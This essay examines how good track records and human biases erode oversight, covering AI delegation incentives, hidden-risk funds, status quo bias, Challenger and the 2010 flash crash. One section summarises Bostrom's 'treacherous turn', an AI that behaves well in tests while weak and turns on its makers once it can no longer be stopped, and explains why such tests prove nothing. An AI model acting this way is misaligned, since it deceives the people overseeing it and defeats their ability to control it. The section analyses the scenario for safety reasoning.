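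*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a fuller model of this conflict. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and verify the result, while the employer judges only the outcome. In the paper's example, a failure is twice as bad for the employer as for the worker. Small differences in how well people verify can then lead to large differences in behaviour, so that one worker checks carefully and another who is slightly worse at verifying doesn't check at all. A better AI can even make some workers less valuable to their employer, because they delegate too much to it. The model is mathematical, so it shows that rational people could behave this way but doesn't measure how many do.

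The programmer doesn't know p and has to estimate it from the record. A cautious programmer who bears the full loss could use the upper bound, 3/n, and stop reading only once 3/n × d × L is less than c. That takes more than 3 × d × L / c clean commands, which is 6,000 in the example. If the agent could destroy a database worth $2 million, the figure would be 6 million. Because the record needed grows in proportion to the possible loss, a few good months may be enough to stop checking for typing errors but far too little to stop checking for commands that could delete a database.

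Moray and Inagaki's sensible monitor, who looks only as often as the risk warrants, would follow a rule like this. But the rule has two weaknesses. First, it considers only the average loss, so it treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million as no worse than losing $1. That is reasonable for a large company but not for someone the loss would ruin. Second, a programmer who stops reading commands also stops noticing some failures, so the track record becomes less informative from then on.

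### Paying someone to stay alert

An employer can pay workers to check an AI's work more than they otherwise would. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two professors at the Wharton business school, found that this gets more expensive as the AI gets more accurate. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises it.

Suppose a supervisor gets a bonus for each failure they catch and nothing otherwise. If an output is a failure with probability p and a check catches a failure with probability d, each check has a p × d chance of earning the bonus. A check that takes effort worth c is then worthwhile only if the bonus is at least c/(p × d). If a check takes 50 cents' worth of effort and catches half of all failures, the bonus has to be at least $100 when the AI fails once in 100 outputs, $1,000 when it fails once in 1,000, and $100,000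 when it fails once in 100,000.

The employer would pay these bonuses so rarely that, despite their size, the average cost per check would stay at 50 cents. But it would be hard to find anyone to work on such terms, because with the most accurate AI, a supervisor would earn one bonus per 200,000 checks. The employer would also have to make sure that each reported failure was real.

Employers could pay for correct outputs instead, but the average cost would then rise sharply. If an AI fails once in 1,000 outputs, careful checking raises the share of correct outputs from 99.9% to 99.95%. To make that improvement worth 50 cents of a supervisor's effort, the employer would have to pay $1,000 for every correct output. A supervisor who checked nothing would still collect that payment 99.9% of the time.

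Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on how accurate the final work is, the amount needed to keep people trying grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. This holds for any payment formula, even if the employer checks a random sample or compares several workers' answers, although some formulas may make the cost grow more slowly.

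Their solution is to plant errors. If one output in 50 contains a deliberate mistake, a bonus of $50 for each one caught is enough in the example above, however good the AI becomes. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or supervisors could learn to spot them and ignore everything else. Planted errors would also let the employer measure how many errors supervisors catch, which is hard to learn from real failures when most missed ones stay hidden.

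Wharton's summary lists other ways an employer might respond, such as delaying adoption, removing the human supervisor and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. It also says that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when an AI rarely fails. Yin and colleagues' model doesn't establish that, because its supervisors care only about pay and effort, while plenty of nurses and pilots check things without a bonus. Still, the model gives a reason for oversight to lapse that is unrelated to satisfaction with the AI.

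### Good records from hidden risks

In the examples so far, nobody was trying to make the record look good. But an investment manager can choose a strategy that will probably produce an excellent record for years and then lose a great deal at once. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners to show how in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (2001). He used real market prices to calculate how the fund would have performed from 1992 to 1999, compared with the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

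| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Months with a loss, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Sharpe ratio (return above a safe investment, relative to volatility) | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Value of $100 after eight years | about $2,721 | about $367 |

The fund's whole strategy was to sell put options, which are a kind of insurance against a fall in the market. Econbrowser, an economics blog, gives an example from when the S&P 500 stood at about 1,250. For around $750, an investor could buy an option that paid $100 for every point the index was below 1,150 on a set date. If the index stayed above 1,150, the seller kept the $750 premium. If it fell to 1,000, the seller owed $15,000. Lo's fund sold options that would pay out if the index fell by more than about 7% within three months. This seldom happened, so in most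 months the fund collected its premiums and looked brilliant.

The record does contain a warning, because the fund lost almost a third of its value in August and September 1998. It recovered the whole loss by the end of November and finished the year up 87.3%, so an investor who had held on might well have concluded that the fund could survive anything. But the eight years did not include a crash like that of October 1987, when the index fell by about a fifth in a single day.

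More data would help only slowly. Lo calculates that an investor would need 475 years of records to estimate the probability of an event that happens in 5% of years to within two percentage points either way. Disclosure might not help much either. Lo describes a second fund that gets the same kind of exposure by trading ordinary shares in 500 companies. An investor could see all its holdings and still mistake it for a fund that buys shares when they are cheap.

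A good record is even weaker evidence of skill when investors choose a fund because its record is the best. If 30 managers have no skill, the luckiest will have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.04 on average, slightly better than that of Capital Decimation Partners. Investors who pick the best performers therefore tend to find managers who were lucky or took risks that had not yet gone wrong.

Lo does not object to selling insurance against disasters, which reinsurance companies do openly, with estimates of the probabilities and money set aside for losses. The danger is that customers mistake the premiums for skill. Real trading losses often have more complicated causes, but any organisation that saves money by dropping a safeguard against rare disasters is making a similar trade. Until a disaster comes, its accounts will look better each year than if it had kept the safeguard.

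### When good behaviour is no evidence

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a future in which a good record misleads people. Driverless trucks and military drones have occasional accidents, and some people call for tighter oversight while others call for smarter machines. As the machines get smarter, accidents become rarer, and people conclude from years of data that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

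In Bostrom's scenario, researchers then build a much more general AI and test it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm. It behaves well, and its behaviour improves as they make it more intelligent. Anyone who still objects has to argue against a long history of false alarms, a clear trend, several powerful industries and a careful set of tests. The researchers let the AI out, and it turns on them. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn". A weak AI may cooperate because people could shut it down or because it has no better way to get what it wants, and these reasons may no longer hold once it becomes powerful.

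An AI can behave well in tests without lying and still behave badly later. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can best do this by giving helpful answers and earning money, which delights the sponsor. Once it is capable enough, it finds that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. The AI's goal never changed, and the sponsor's satisfaction up to that point was real.

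Bayes' rule shows why the tests can't establish that Bostrom's AI is safe. After someone sees a system's record, the odds that it is safe equal the earlier odds multiplied by the chance that a safe system would produce that record, divided by the chance that a dangerous one would. A system that fails once in 100 uses has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, so passing them all is excellent evidence against that kind of danger. But Bostrom's AI would pass whether or not it was safe. The two chances are therefore equal, and no number of passed tests changes the odds. In general, a record is no evidence of how safe a system will be in new conditions if safe and dangerous systems would have behaved identically in the old ones.

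Bostrom's story does not show that such an AI is likely. A real system might be clumsier and give itself away while it was still weak, in which case a clean record would be some evidence of safety. If the ratio is 1, the record is not evidence of danger either. Someone who had good reasons to think the AI was safe before the tests can still think so, but the tests give them no further reason to.

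To get evidence about whether a system is safe, testers need conditions in which safe and dangerous systems would behave differently. Ladkin's assessors created such conditions when they switched on the GPS jammer. Creating them is much harder for an AI that would misbehave only once people could no longer stop it, because testers would have to make it believe that they could no longer stop it.

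## Why do people defend the arrangement they already have?

A good track record is one reason to leave a system alone. But people also keep arrangements with no particular record, apparently just because they already have them. Samuelson and Zeckhauser reported the first controlled experiments on this habit in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988).

Researchers gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA. For one question, some students imagined that a great-uncle had left them a large sum of money, which they could put into a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Others imagined that he had left them a portfolio, much of it already in one of those four investments. The question stated that taxes and fees on any change would be insignificant, so the existing investment had no practical advantage. When the inheritance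 was cash, 32% of students chose municipal bonds. When much of the portfolio was already in municipal bonds, 47% chose them, and when it was in another investment, 21% did.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised their results with two equations. If a share N of people choose an option when nothing is labelled as the existing arrangement, about 0.17 + 0.83N choose it when it is the existing arrangement, and about 0.83N choose it when something else is. An option that half of people would choose without labels is therefore chosen by about 59% when it is the existing arrangement. If four options are equally popular without labels, the one labelled as the existing arrangement gets about 38% instead of 25%.

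The advantage of being the status quo is 0.17 × (1 − N), where N is the share of people who would otherwise choose the option, so it is largest for options that few people would choose. This is partly arithmetic, because an option that 90% of people already want has little room to gain. Still, the pattern fits poorly with the idea that people defend a system because it serves them well, since status quo bias seems to add the most support to arrangements that people care little about.

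The students had no money at stake, and many of the groups were small. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions in two online experiments with 627 people in all. They found the bias in the questions about dividing a road-safety budget, investing the inheritance and choosing between academic jobs, but little or no bias in the one about the colour of a new car. Xiao and colleagues point out that a buyer can change the colour just by asking the dealer, whereas people thinking about a new job may imagine drawbacks not mentioned in the question, such as having to move house and make new friends.

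### Health plans and pensions

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real decisions. Only about 3% of Harvard's employees switched health plans each year. That alone doesn't show bias, since people may stay in a plan because they like it. So the researchers compared long-standing members with people of the same age who had recently joined and had no existing plan to keep. The table gives the percentage of each group in the traditional Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, the dominant choice in 1980.

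| Age | New members | Long-standing members |
|---|---|---|
| 21–31 | 6.4% | 27.4% |
| 32–41 | 12.4% | 33.0% |
| 42–51 | 22.7% | 43.1% |
| 52–61 | 24.7% | 50.0% |

These are large differences, but some members may have been loyal to their doctors rather than to the plan. Blue Cross let members choose their own physician, and someone who has seen the same doctor for twenty years has more to lose by leaving than a new patient does. When a cheaper Blue Cross plan with the same freedom of choice became available in 1985, 466 members of the old plan moved to it within a year. Many people were evidently willing to switch when they could keep their doctor.

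The pension data are weaker evidence than they first appear. Once a year, members of TIAA-CREF, a retirement scheme for American university staff, could change how they divided new contributions between bonds and shares at no cost, and only 28% had ever done so. But new and long-standing members of the same age had mostly chosen similar splits. Among people in their thirties, 49% of new members and 48% of long-standing ones divided their contributions equally. Members were slow to change, but few seem to have ended up with a split that newcomers would have rejected.

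### Reasons and errors

Psychologists and economists have proposed many causes of status quo bias, and some of them are sensible. Loss aversion, giving losses more weight than equal gains, is the one they most often treat as an error. Suppose a new check on a coding agent would take a programmer 10 minutes a day and save 15 minutes of repairs. The check is worth having, but a programmer who counts losses double weighs a loss of 20 minutes against a gain of 15 and turns it down.

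Now suppose that another check takes 15 minutes and saves only 10. A programmer who already has this check would gain 15 minutes and lose 10 by dropping it, but the loss counts double, so the programmer keeps it. Because of loss aversion, programmers reject a good check and keep a bad one, only because of which arrangement came first.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser saw the same pattern when they asked students to put a price on moving an imaginary company's office, with the new landlord covering the moving costs. Students whose company was in an old building would pay about 10% of the rent to move to a newer, better-located one. Students who started in the newer building wanted 22% off to move to the old one. But the bias also appeared in questions that didn't describe anything as a gain or a loss, so loss aversion can't be the whole explanation.

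Real switching costs are a good reason to keep an existing system. A hospital that adds a new check to its software may have to retrain staff and see fewer patients for a month, and it should take that into account. It should not count money it has already spent, because no decision can recover it. In a classroom exercise that Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe, students read that a new product was doing badly after a year. About 60% of those who had made the launch decision chose to keep investing, compared with about 35% of those who read that another team had made it. People who chose a system may likewise be slower than their successors to admit that it needs checking.

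People also tend to feel more regret when a bad outcome follows from something they did than when it follows from something they left alone. A manager who adds a safety review that delays a product has caused the delay. If the same manager adds no review and the product later leaks customers' card details, the leak feels more like bad luck. Someone choosing only for themselves may reasonably want to avoid regret. But that is a poor reason to do nothing when the harm would fall on others, because a leak harms customers just as much whether it follows from the manager's action or inaction.

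Finally, people may assume, often correctly, that an existing arrangement was chosen for a reason. A new official who inherits a budget can suppose that somebody once thought about it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser concede that students answering the road-safety question may have reasoned this way. That question produced the strongest bias in Xiao and colleagues' replication, while the car question, where hidden reasons and hidden costs are both implausible, produced the weakest. So a fair amount of what the experiments measured may have been reasonable caution.

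The assumption fails when nobody thought about the arrangement in the first place. A quarter of TIAA-CREF members said their original split had been a guess, and many people must have kept such guesses for years. Governments do something similar. Samuelson and Zeckhauser cite a review of 29 large social programmes that policymakers tended to regard as successes, even though most evaluations could not establish whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

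### New checks and old ones

All four causes lead people to defend whatever level of oversight came first. Before an organisation adopts a system, the existing arrangement is to do without it, so the same causes make people cautious about adopting it. Once people are using a lightly checked system, a new check looks like a loss, and whoever proposes it has to justify it. Where a check already exists, whoever wants to remove it has to justify removing it.

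Xiao and colleagues describe a real example from 1993 research on car insurance in two neighbouring American states. Drivers in Pennsylvania had a full right to sue unless they gave it up for a lower premium, and 75% kept it. Drivers in New Jersey had a limited right unless they paid extra for the full one, and only 20% paid. Like an audit, a right to sue is a protection that people pay for constantly and seldom use, though it is not quite oversight. Prices and drivers may have differed between the states, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of 55 percentage points.

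If the same thing happens with AI, people's first experience of a tool may have a lasting effect on how much checking they want. New users of Claude Code who start with automated review might see approval prompts as a new chore, while people who started with prompts might feel they had lost control if the prompts were removed. This prediction would be easy to test.

Status quo bias explains why people don't ask for new checks better than it explains why they fight them. The students only ticked a familiar option on a form, which is much more passive than signing a petition. People can also have the bias without being satisfied, although Xiao and colleagues mention some research that links it to good moods, perhaps because people who feel good want to keep feeling that way.

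### Lucky escapes

People also judge decisions by their results, which can make an unsafe arrangement look wise. In the five studies in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and monetary gambles to undergraduates and told them how each had turned out. The participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had had, so the outcome added no information about the quality of the decision. But they rated the thinking as better and the decision maker as more competent when the outcome was good. They were also more willing to let that person decide for them, which is close to giving up oversight of someone because of a lucky result.

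The first of these studies had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) and again found the bias. Outside the laboratory, judging by outcomes is often less of a mistake, because people who can't see how a system works do learn something from whether it worked. They err when they already know what the risks were and still give weight to the outcome.

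Outcome bias matters most when a disaster nearly happens. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define near misses as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. Students and NASA staff in their study rated project managers who had escaped failure by luck about as highly as those who had simply succeeded. In a second experiment, everyone received the same failure data, but people who also read about earlier near misses made riskier choices. Dillon and Tinsley attribute this to near misses lowering the risk people feel, even when the risk they could calculate is unchanged.

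Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer database, but a colleague happened to copy it that morning. The programmer now knows the agent can do this, and should check it more closely from then on. But because the company lost nothing, the programmer may instead remember it as the day the backup worked.

Near misses don't always reassure people. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but became more careful when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. *Close encounters* (Dillon) describes a study of South Carolina in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed the state and Hurricane Fran later approached. The researchers looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore a warning after experiencing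 a false alarm, and did not find one.

### Challenger and the eroded seals

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of the booster rockets. NASA knew that hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights and had come to accept it, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance.

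Engineers come to accept burned seals on the shuttle gradually, without ever making a single decision to fly with them. They find damage that the design was not supposed to allow, study it, conclude that enough of a safety margin remains, and approve the next flight. The shuttle returns safely, so some damage now counts as normal. When slightly worse damage appears, they compare it with the last flight instead of with the original design.

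In *System Effects*, Vaughan argues that each decision made sense to the people who made it. NASA treated the shuttle as an operational vehicle although it was experimental, and parts of it behaved unexpectedly on every mission. An eroded O-ring did not stand out as a sign of danger among so many anomalies.

The flights were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th mission. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss are compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in eight. The O-ring erosion was much better evidence about the shuttle's safety, because it showed that the booster joint was not working as its designers had intended.

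Foam from the fuel tank struck the shuttle *Columbia* 81.9 seconds into its last flight, in 2003. In its *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked why NASA had kept flying with known foam problems, and why managers had decided that the strike was no threat despite their engineers' concerns. Sally Ride, who served on the inquiries into both accidents, heard "echoes" of *Challenger*. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that makes the comparison, so it is weaker confirmation of her theory than it appears.

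In Vaughan's theory, tight budgets, schedule pressure and "structural secrecy" (poor communication between layers of NASA's administration) also play a large role, and satisfaction with past success isn't the main cause. Two disasters can't show how often the process ends badly, because few people write histories of known defects that never killed anyone. Condemning NASA's engineers simply because the shuttle was lost would be outcome bias too. The better criticism is that they kept revising what counted as acceptable damage after seeing the damage.

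### When people see a machine fail

So far, people seem to forgive too much, but research on algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use algorithms even when they outperform people, suggests that they can also forgive too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies of how people react when they see a statistical model make mistakes.

In the first study, 361 people used application data to predict how well MBA students had done. Before making the ten predictions that counted, some watched a model make 15 predictions, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither. Anyone who saw or made a prediction then learned the right answer. Participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus, which was $1 for each of the ten that came within five percentiles of the truth. People who had seen the model's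 predictions were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 from their own predictions.

Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both kinds of prediction saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model's errors reduced people's confidence in it, but seeing humans make larger errors mostly did not reduce their confidence in humans. The effect was weaker in one study, where people predicted how U.S. states ranked for air travel. Dietvorst and colleagues repeated that study with 1,036 people and found the effect clearly, even though the human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

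Participants who had not seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in human forecasters. The others reasonably lost some of that confidence when they learned that its predictions about MBA students were off by about 23 percentiles on average, but they were wrong to prefer human predictions, which were off by about 27. Aversion to algorithms also depends on the task. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reviews earlier research and identifies subjective tasks and high-risk decisions as conditions that make it stronger.

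The model in these studies made visible errors from the beginning. Nobody had relied on it for months without trouble, so we can infer little from the results about how a long-satisfied user would react to a first failure. Participants could also stop using the model without losing anything, whereas a company that has built its work around an AI system cannot.

Still, the research suggests that people may be very tolerant of a system until they see it make errors, and then easily lose that tolerance. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants learned the right answer after every prediction, but people who use software at work rarely do. Like the participants in the 1993 cockpit experiments, they may never learn about the failures they miss, so a system can fail often and still keep their trust.

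Seeing a problem doesn't always lead people to act on it. NASA's engineers saw the erosion but had come to count it as acceptable, and they carried on. Participants in the forecasting studies, by contrast, saw every prediction next to the right answer. The deciding factor may be whether people count an event as a failure, but these studies differ in too many other ways to settle that.

Any new caution may also be short-lived. In the 2026 study of programmers and a coding agent, a single correct task seemed to undo the alertness that followed an obvious failure. However, the numbers were small, and the programmers had not worked with that agent for long. AI reviewers now do some of this checking, and they may also be biased. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that language models are biased in how they treat the two, though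 not consistently.

Losing trust in a system is also different from wanting someone to oversee it. A person who stops using a faulty tool protects themselves, but not the people who still use it or are affected by it. Dietvorst and colleagues offered only a choice between the model and a human forecaster, so they could not tell whether people would have preferred to keep the model and have someone check it.

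*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This suggests that many people who have seen a machine make mistakes would keep it if they had some control over it. But the control that satisfies them may be too small to protect anyone, since adjusting a forecast by a few points helps little when it is wrong by fifty.

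## Did algorithmic trading escape scrutiny because it seemed to work?

People involved in algorithmic trading had far more to lose than students answering questionnaires. During the 2000s, American exchanges, brokers and fund managers moved most share trading from people to computer programs, with trillions of dollars at stake. For several years, investors liked the results they could see. Then the "flash crash" occurred in May 2010, and the broker Knight Capital nearly collapsed in August 2012. If satisfaction weakens oversight, we would expect to find that regulators and investors checked too little before these failures because the results had been good.

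### What investors got

A trading algorithm is a program that decides when, where and at what price to send orders. A pension fund that wants to sell a million shares may use one to split the sale into thousands of small orders, so that other traders don't notice the large sale and lower their bids. High-frequency traders use much faster programs to trade with their own money, often holding a share for only seconds. Many act as market makers, offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one.

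The gap between those two prices is called the spread, and other investors pay it. Someone who buys 1,000 shares and immediately sells them loses $60 if the spread is six cents and $10 if it is one cent. Until 2001, American exchanges quoted prices in sixteenths of a dollar, so spreads could hardly fall below six cents. They then switched to cents, and spreads on heavily traded shares often fell to one cent.

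The programs weren't responsible for that change in the rules, but they did help. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange introduced automatic quotes for some shares before others. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) used this staggered introduction to measure the effect of algorithmic trading, and found that it narrowed spreads for large companies but had no clear effect for small ones.

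Trading also became faster. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, reported in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) that the New York Stock Exchange took an average of 10.1 seconds to carry out a small order in January 2005 and 0.7 seconds in October 2009. In April 2010, the fund manager Vanguard told the SEC that the cost of buying and later selling a share had fallen by about 1% of its price over ten to fifteen years. Vanguard estimated that, with this saving, $10,000 in a fund that replaced all its holdings every year would grow to about $132,000 over 30 years, instead of $100,000.

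Some people in the industry disputed this picture. Sal Arnuk and Joseph Saluzzi, who ran a small brokerage called Themis Trading, argued from 2008 that high-frequency traders were detecting large investors' orders and trading ahead of them. The spread measures the cost of a small order, but a fund selling a million shares loses more from the price falling as it sells, and that loss is much harder to measure. By 2010 the average trade had shrunk to fewer than 300 shares, according to Schapiro's *Statement on Market Structure Concept Release Before the Commission Open Meeting* (2010), so a large seller had to make more small trades, giving others more to detect.

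High-frequency traders emphasised the benefits of algorithmic trading. On 30 April 2010, six days before the flash crash, the high-frequency trading firm Hudson River Trading (2010) wrote to the SEC that its automated strategies "provide liquidity and facilitate price discovery", meaning that they make it easy to trade and help prices reflect what shares are worth. That was probably true on most days.

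### What regulators were asking, and what they could see

The SEC had already announced, on 13 January 2010, a unanimous vote to ask the public about high-frequency trading and other practices (SEC, 2010). Its concept release, a document that invites comment before the agency proposes rules, asked whether existing rules had kept pace with the technology.

Langton's *SEC initiates review of market structure issues* (2010) lists three rules that the SEC had already proposed. One would have banned flash orders, which let selected traders see an order a fraction of a second before everyone else. Another concerned trading venues that hide their prices, and a third would make brokers put controls on the orders they send to exchanges. A law-firm memo from the same month, Owens and Nicolas's *SEC's Equity Market Structure Concept Release Highlights Potential New Regulatory Initiatives* (2010), describes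 "intense media coverage and Congressional scrutiny" of such practices.

Politicians and regulators were asking questions about algorithmic trading even though investors were paying less to trade, which doesn't fit well with the idea that good results kept scrutiny away. But many of the complaints were about fairness, such as who got to see an order first. Far fewer people were asking what would happen if many programs stopped buying at once.

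Regulators also lacked the data to follow what the programs did. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the old arrangements. To find out who had traded a share, investigators sent brokers requests through a system called electronic blue sheets. Legal settlements in 1996 and 2000 also required the industry to build separate records for Nasdaq shares and for options. No single record followed orders across all the exchanges, and combining the separate ones was slow and prone to error. A different agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), oversaw futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date.

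### The crash of 6 May 2010

Investors were worried about Greece's debts that day before anything went wrong. By 2:00 p.m. the Dow Jones index of large companies had fallen 161 points, or 1.5%, as the SEC's chair told the Senate two weeks later. Staff from the two agencies reconstructed what happened next in a joint report published on 30 September 2010.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. E-minis are futures that rise and fall with the S&P 500 index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that the press widely identified the seller as Waddell & Reed. The company had made a similar sale before, partly by hand, which took more than five hours. This time a program completed the sale in about 20 minutes. It aimed to sell 9% of the previous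 minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers, but at about 2:41 they began to sell what they had bought. They then bought and resold contracts among themselves, which The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) calls "hot potato" trading. If ten traders pass one contract along a chain, the volume rises by ten although nobody has kept the contract. The fund's program set its selling speed by volume alone, so this extra trading made it sell faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with.

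The price of the E-mini fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned after the pause, and the price began to recover.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved sharply, so that a person could check for problems. Each pause made sense for the firm, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Some orders then met "stub quotes", offers to trade at prices such as a penny or $100,000. Market makers posted these only because they had to quote some price, and never expected anyone to accept them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. The Dow fell by almost 1,000 points at its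 lowest and had regained most of the loss by 3:00.

People still disagree about the cause of the flash crash. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart*, a statement on the joint report, that "there was no one culprit". CME, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the fund's sale made up less than 9% of trading volume while it lasted, and that more than half of the selling took place as prices were rising. Traders at an industry conference covered in WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain* also doubted that one sale could explain the crash.

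In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty the next year. The regulators' joint report on the flash crash of May 6, 2010 had not mentioned him. His orders may have added to the pressure on prices that day, but he had used the same methods on many days without a crash, so they can't be the whole explanation.

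*The Flash Crash* presents data on individual E-mini traders. Total volume was 5.1 million contracts on 6 May, up from an average of 2.4 million over the previous three days, but the 16 high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on those days. A regulator who had watched these firms for months would therefore have learned little about what the same behaviour would do when a very large seller arrived.

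### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in American shares, including orders from many small investors. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how the firm lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July, Knight updated the program that sent its orders to exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg was designed to keep sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's whole order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Seven years later, a technician copying the new code to Knight's eight servers missed one, and no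 second person checked the work.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders continuously, turning 212 customer orders into about four million trades.

Senior staff could see a huge position building in an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell which one was producing them. Trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and the old fault started there too. The losses brought Knight close to bankruptcy, and the SEC fined it $12 million, according to the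 Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Power Peg caused no trouble for nine years, but nobody used it in that time. Those years count as zero tests under the rule of three, so it seems wrong to call this complacency after years of success. When Knight's compliance staff reviewed the firm's safeguards in 2011, they listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, but did not consider what would happen if the order program itself malfunctioned.

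But Knight had trouble as recently as October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that fault without asking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. This looks more like NASA's treatment of the damaged seals than like contentment. The SEC's order blames missing procedures and doesn't mention how satisfied anyone was.

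### The rules that followed

Knight was already subject to the market access rule, the new rule on brokers' controls. The SEC had proposed it before the flash crash and adopted it that November. Knight's chief executive signed the required annual certificate in March 2012, which stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The rule did not prevent the failure, but it gave the SEC grounds to punish Knight.

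| Rule | Proposed | Took effect | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access rule: brokers must control the orders they send | January 2010 | July to November 2011 | Still in force in 2025 |
| Trading pauses for individual shares | May 2010 | June 2010 | Price bands replaced the first version from 2013 and became permanent in 2019 |
| Consolidated audit trail: one record of orders across exchanges | May 2010 | Complete in July 2024 | The SEC proposed in November 2026 to run it directly |
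| Regulation SCI: exchanges must test and secure their systems | March 2013 | November 2015 | The SEC dropped a plan to include large brokers in June 2025 |
| MiFID II: European rules on algorithmic trading | October 2011 | January 2018 | A revision applied from September 2025 |

Exchanges introduced the trading pauses within five weeks because doing so required little rebuilding. Regulators also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market from a 10% fall to 7%. The fall of about 9% on 6 May had not triggered a halt. The new threshold triggered four halts in March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States.

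MiFID II goes further than the American rules by regulating algorithmic trading as an activity. A firm has to tell its regulator that it uses algorithms, test them, and be able to cancel all its orders at once. Regulation SCI applies to exchanges and similar institutions but not to ordinary brokers, so a firm like Knight still falls outside it.

The Consolidated Audit Trail took fourteen years from proposal to completion, and firms have fought over it ever since. In 2016, the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, complained that costs had "ballooned beyond belief" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Much of the increase came from growth in trading. The system's designers planned for 14.6 trillion records a year, but it received 154 trillion in 2024,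 so the cost per record was less than half what the SEC had expected.

In July 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the method for sharing the costs of the Consolidated Audit Trail but left the system running, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The SEC approved a new method in March 2026. Within days, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association, a brokers' trade group, challenged it in court, according to the association's *ASA, Citadel Securities File Lawsuit Challenging SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Funding Order*. The association also objected to assigning every investor an identification number. *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026) supported the challenge.

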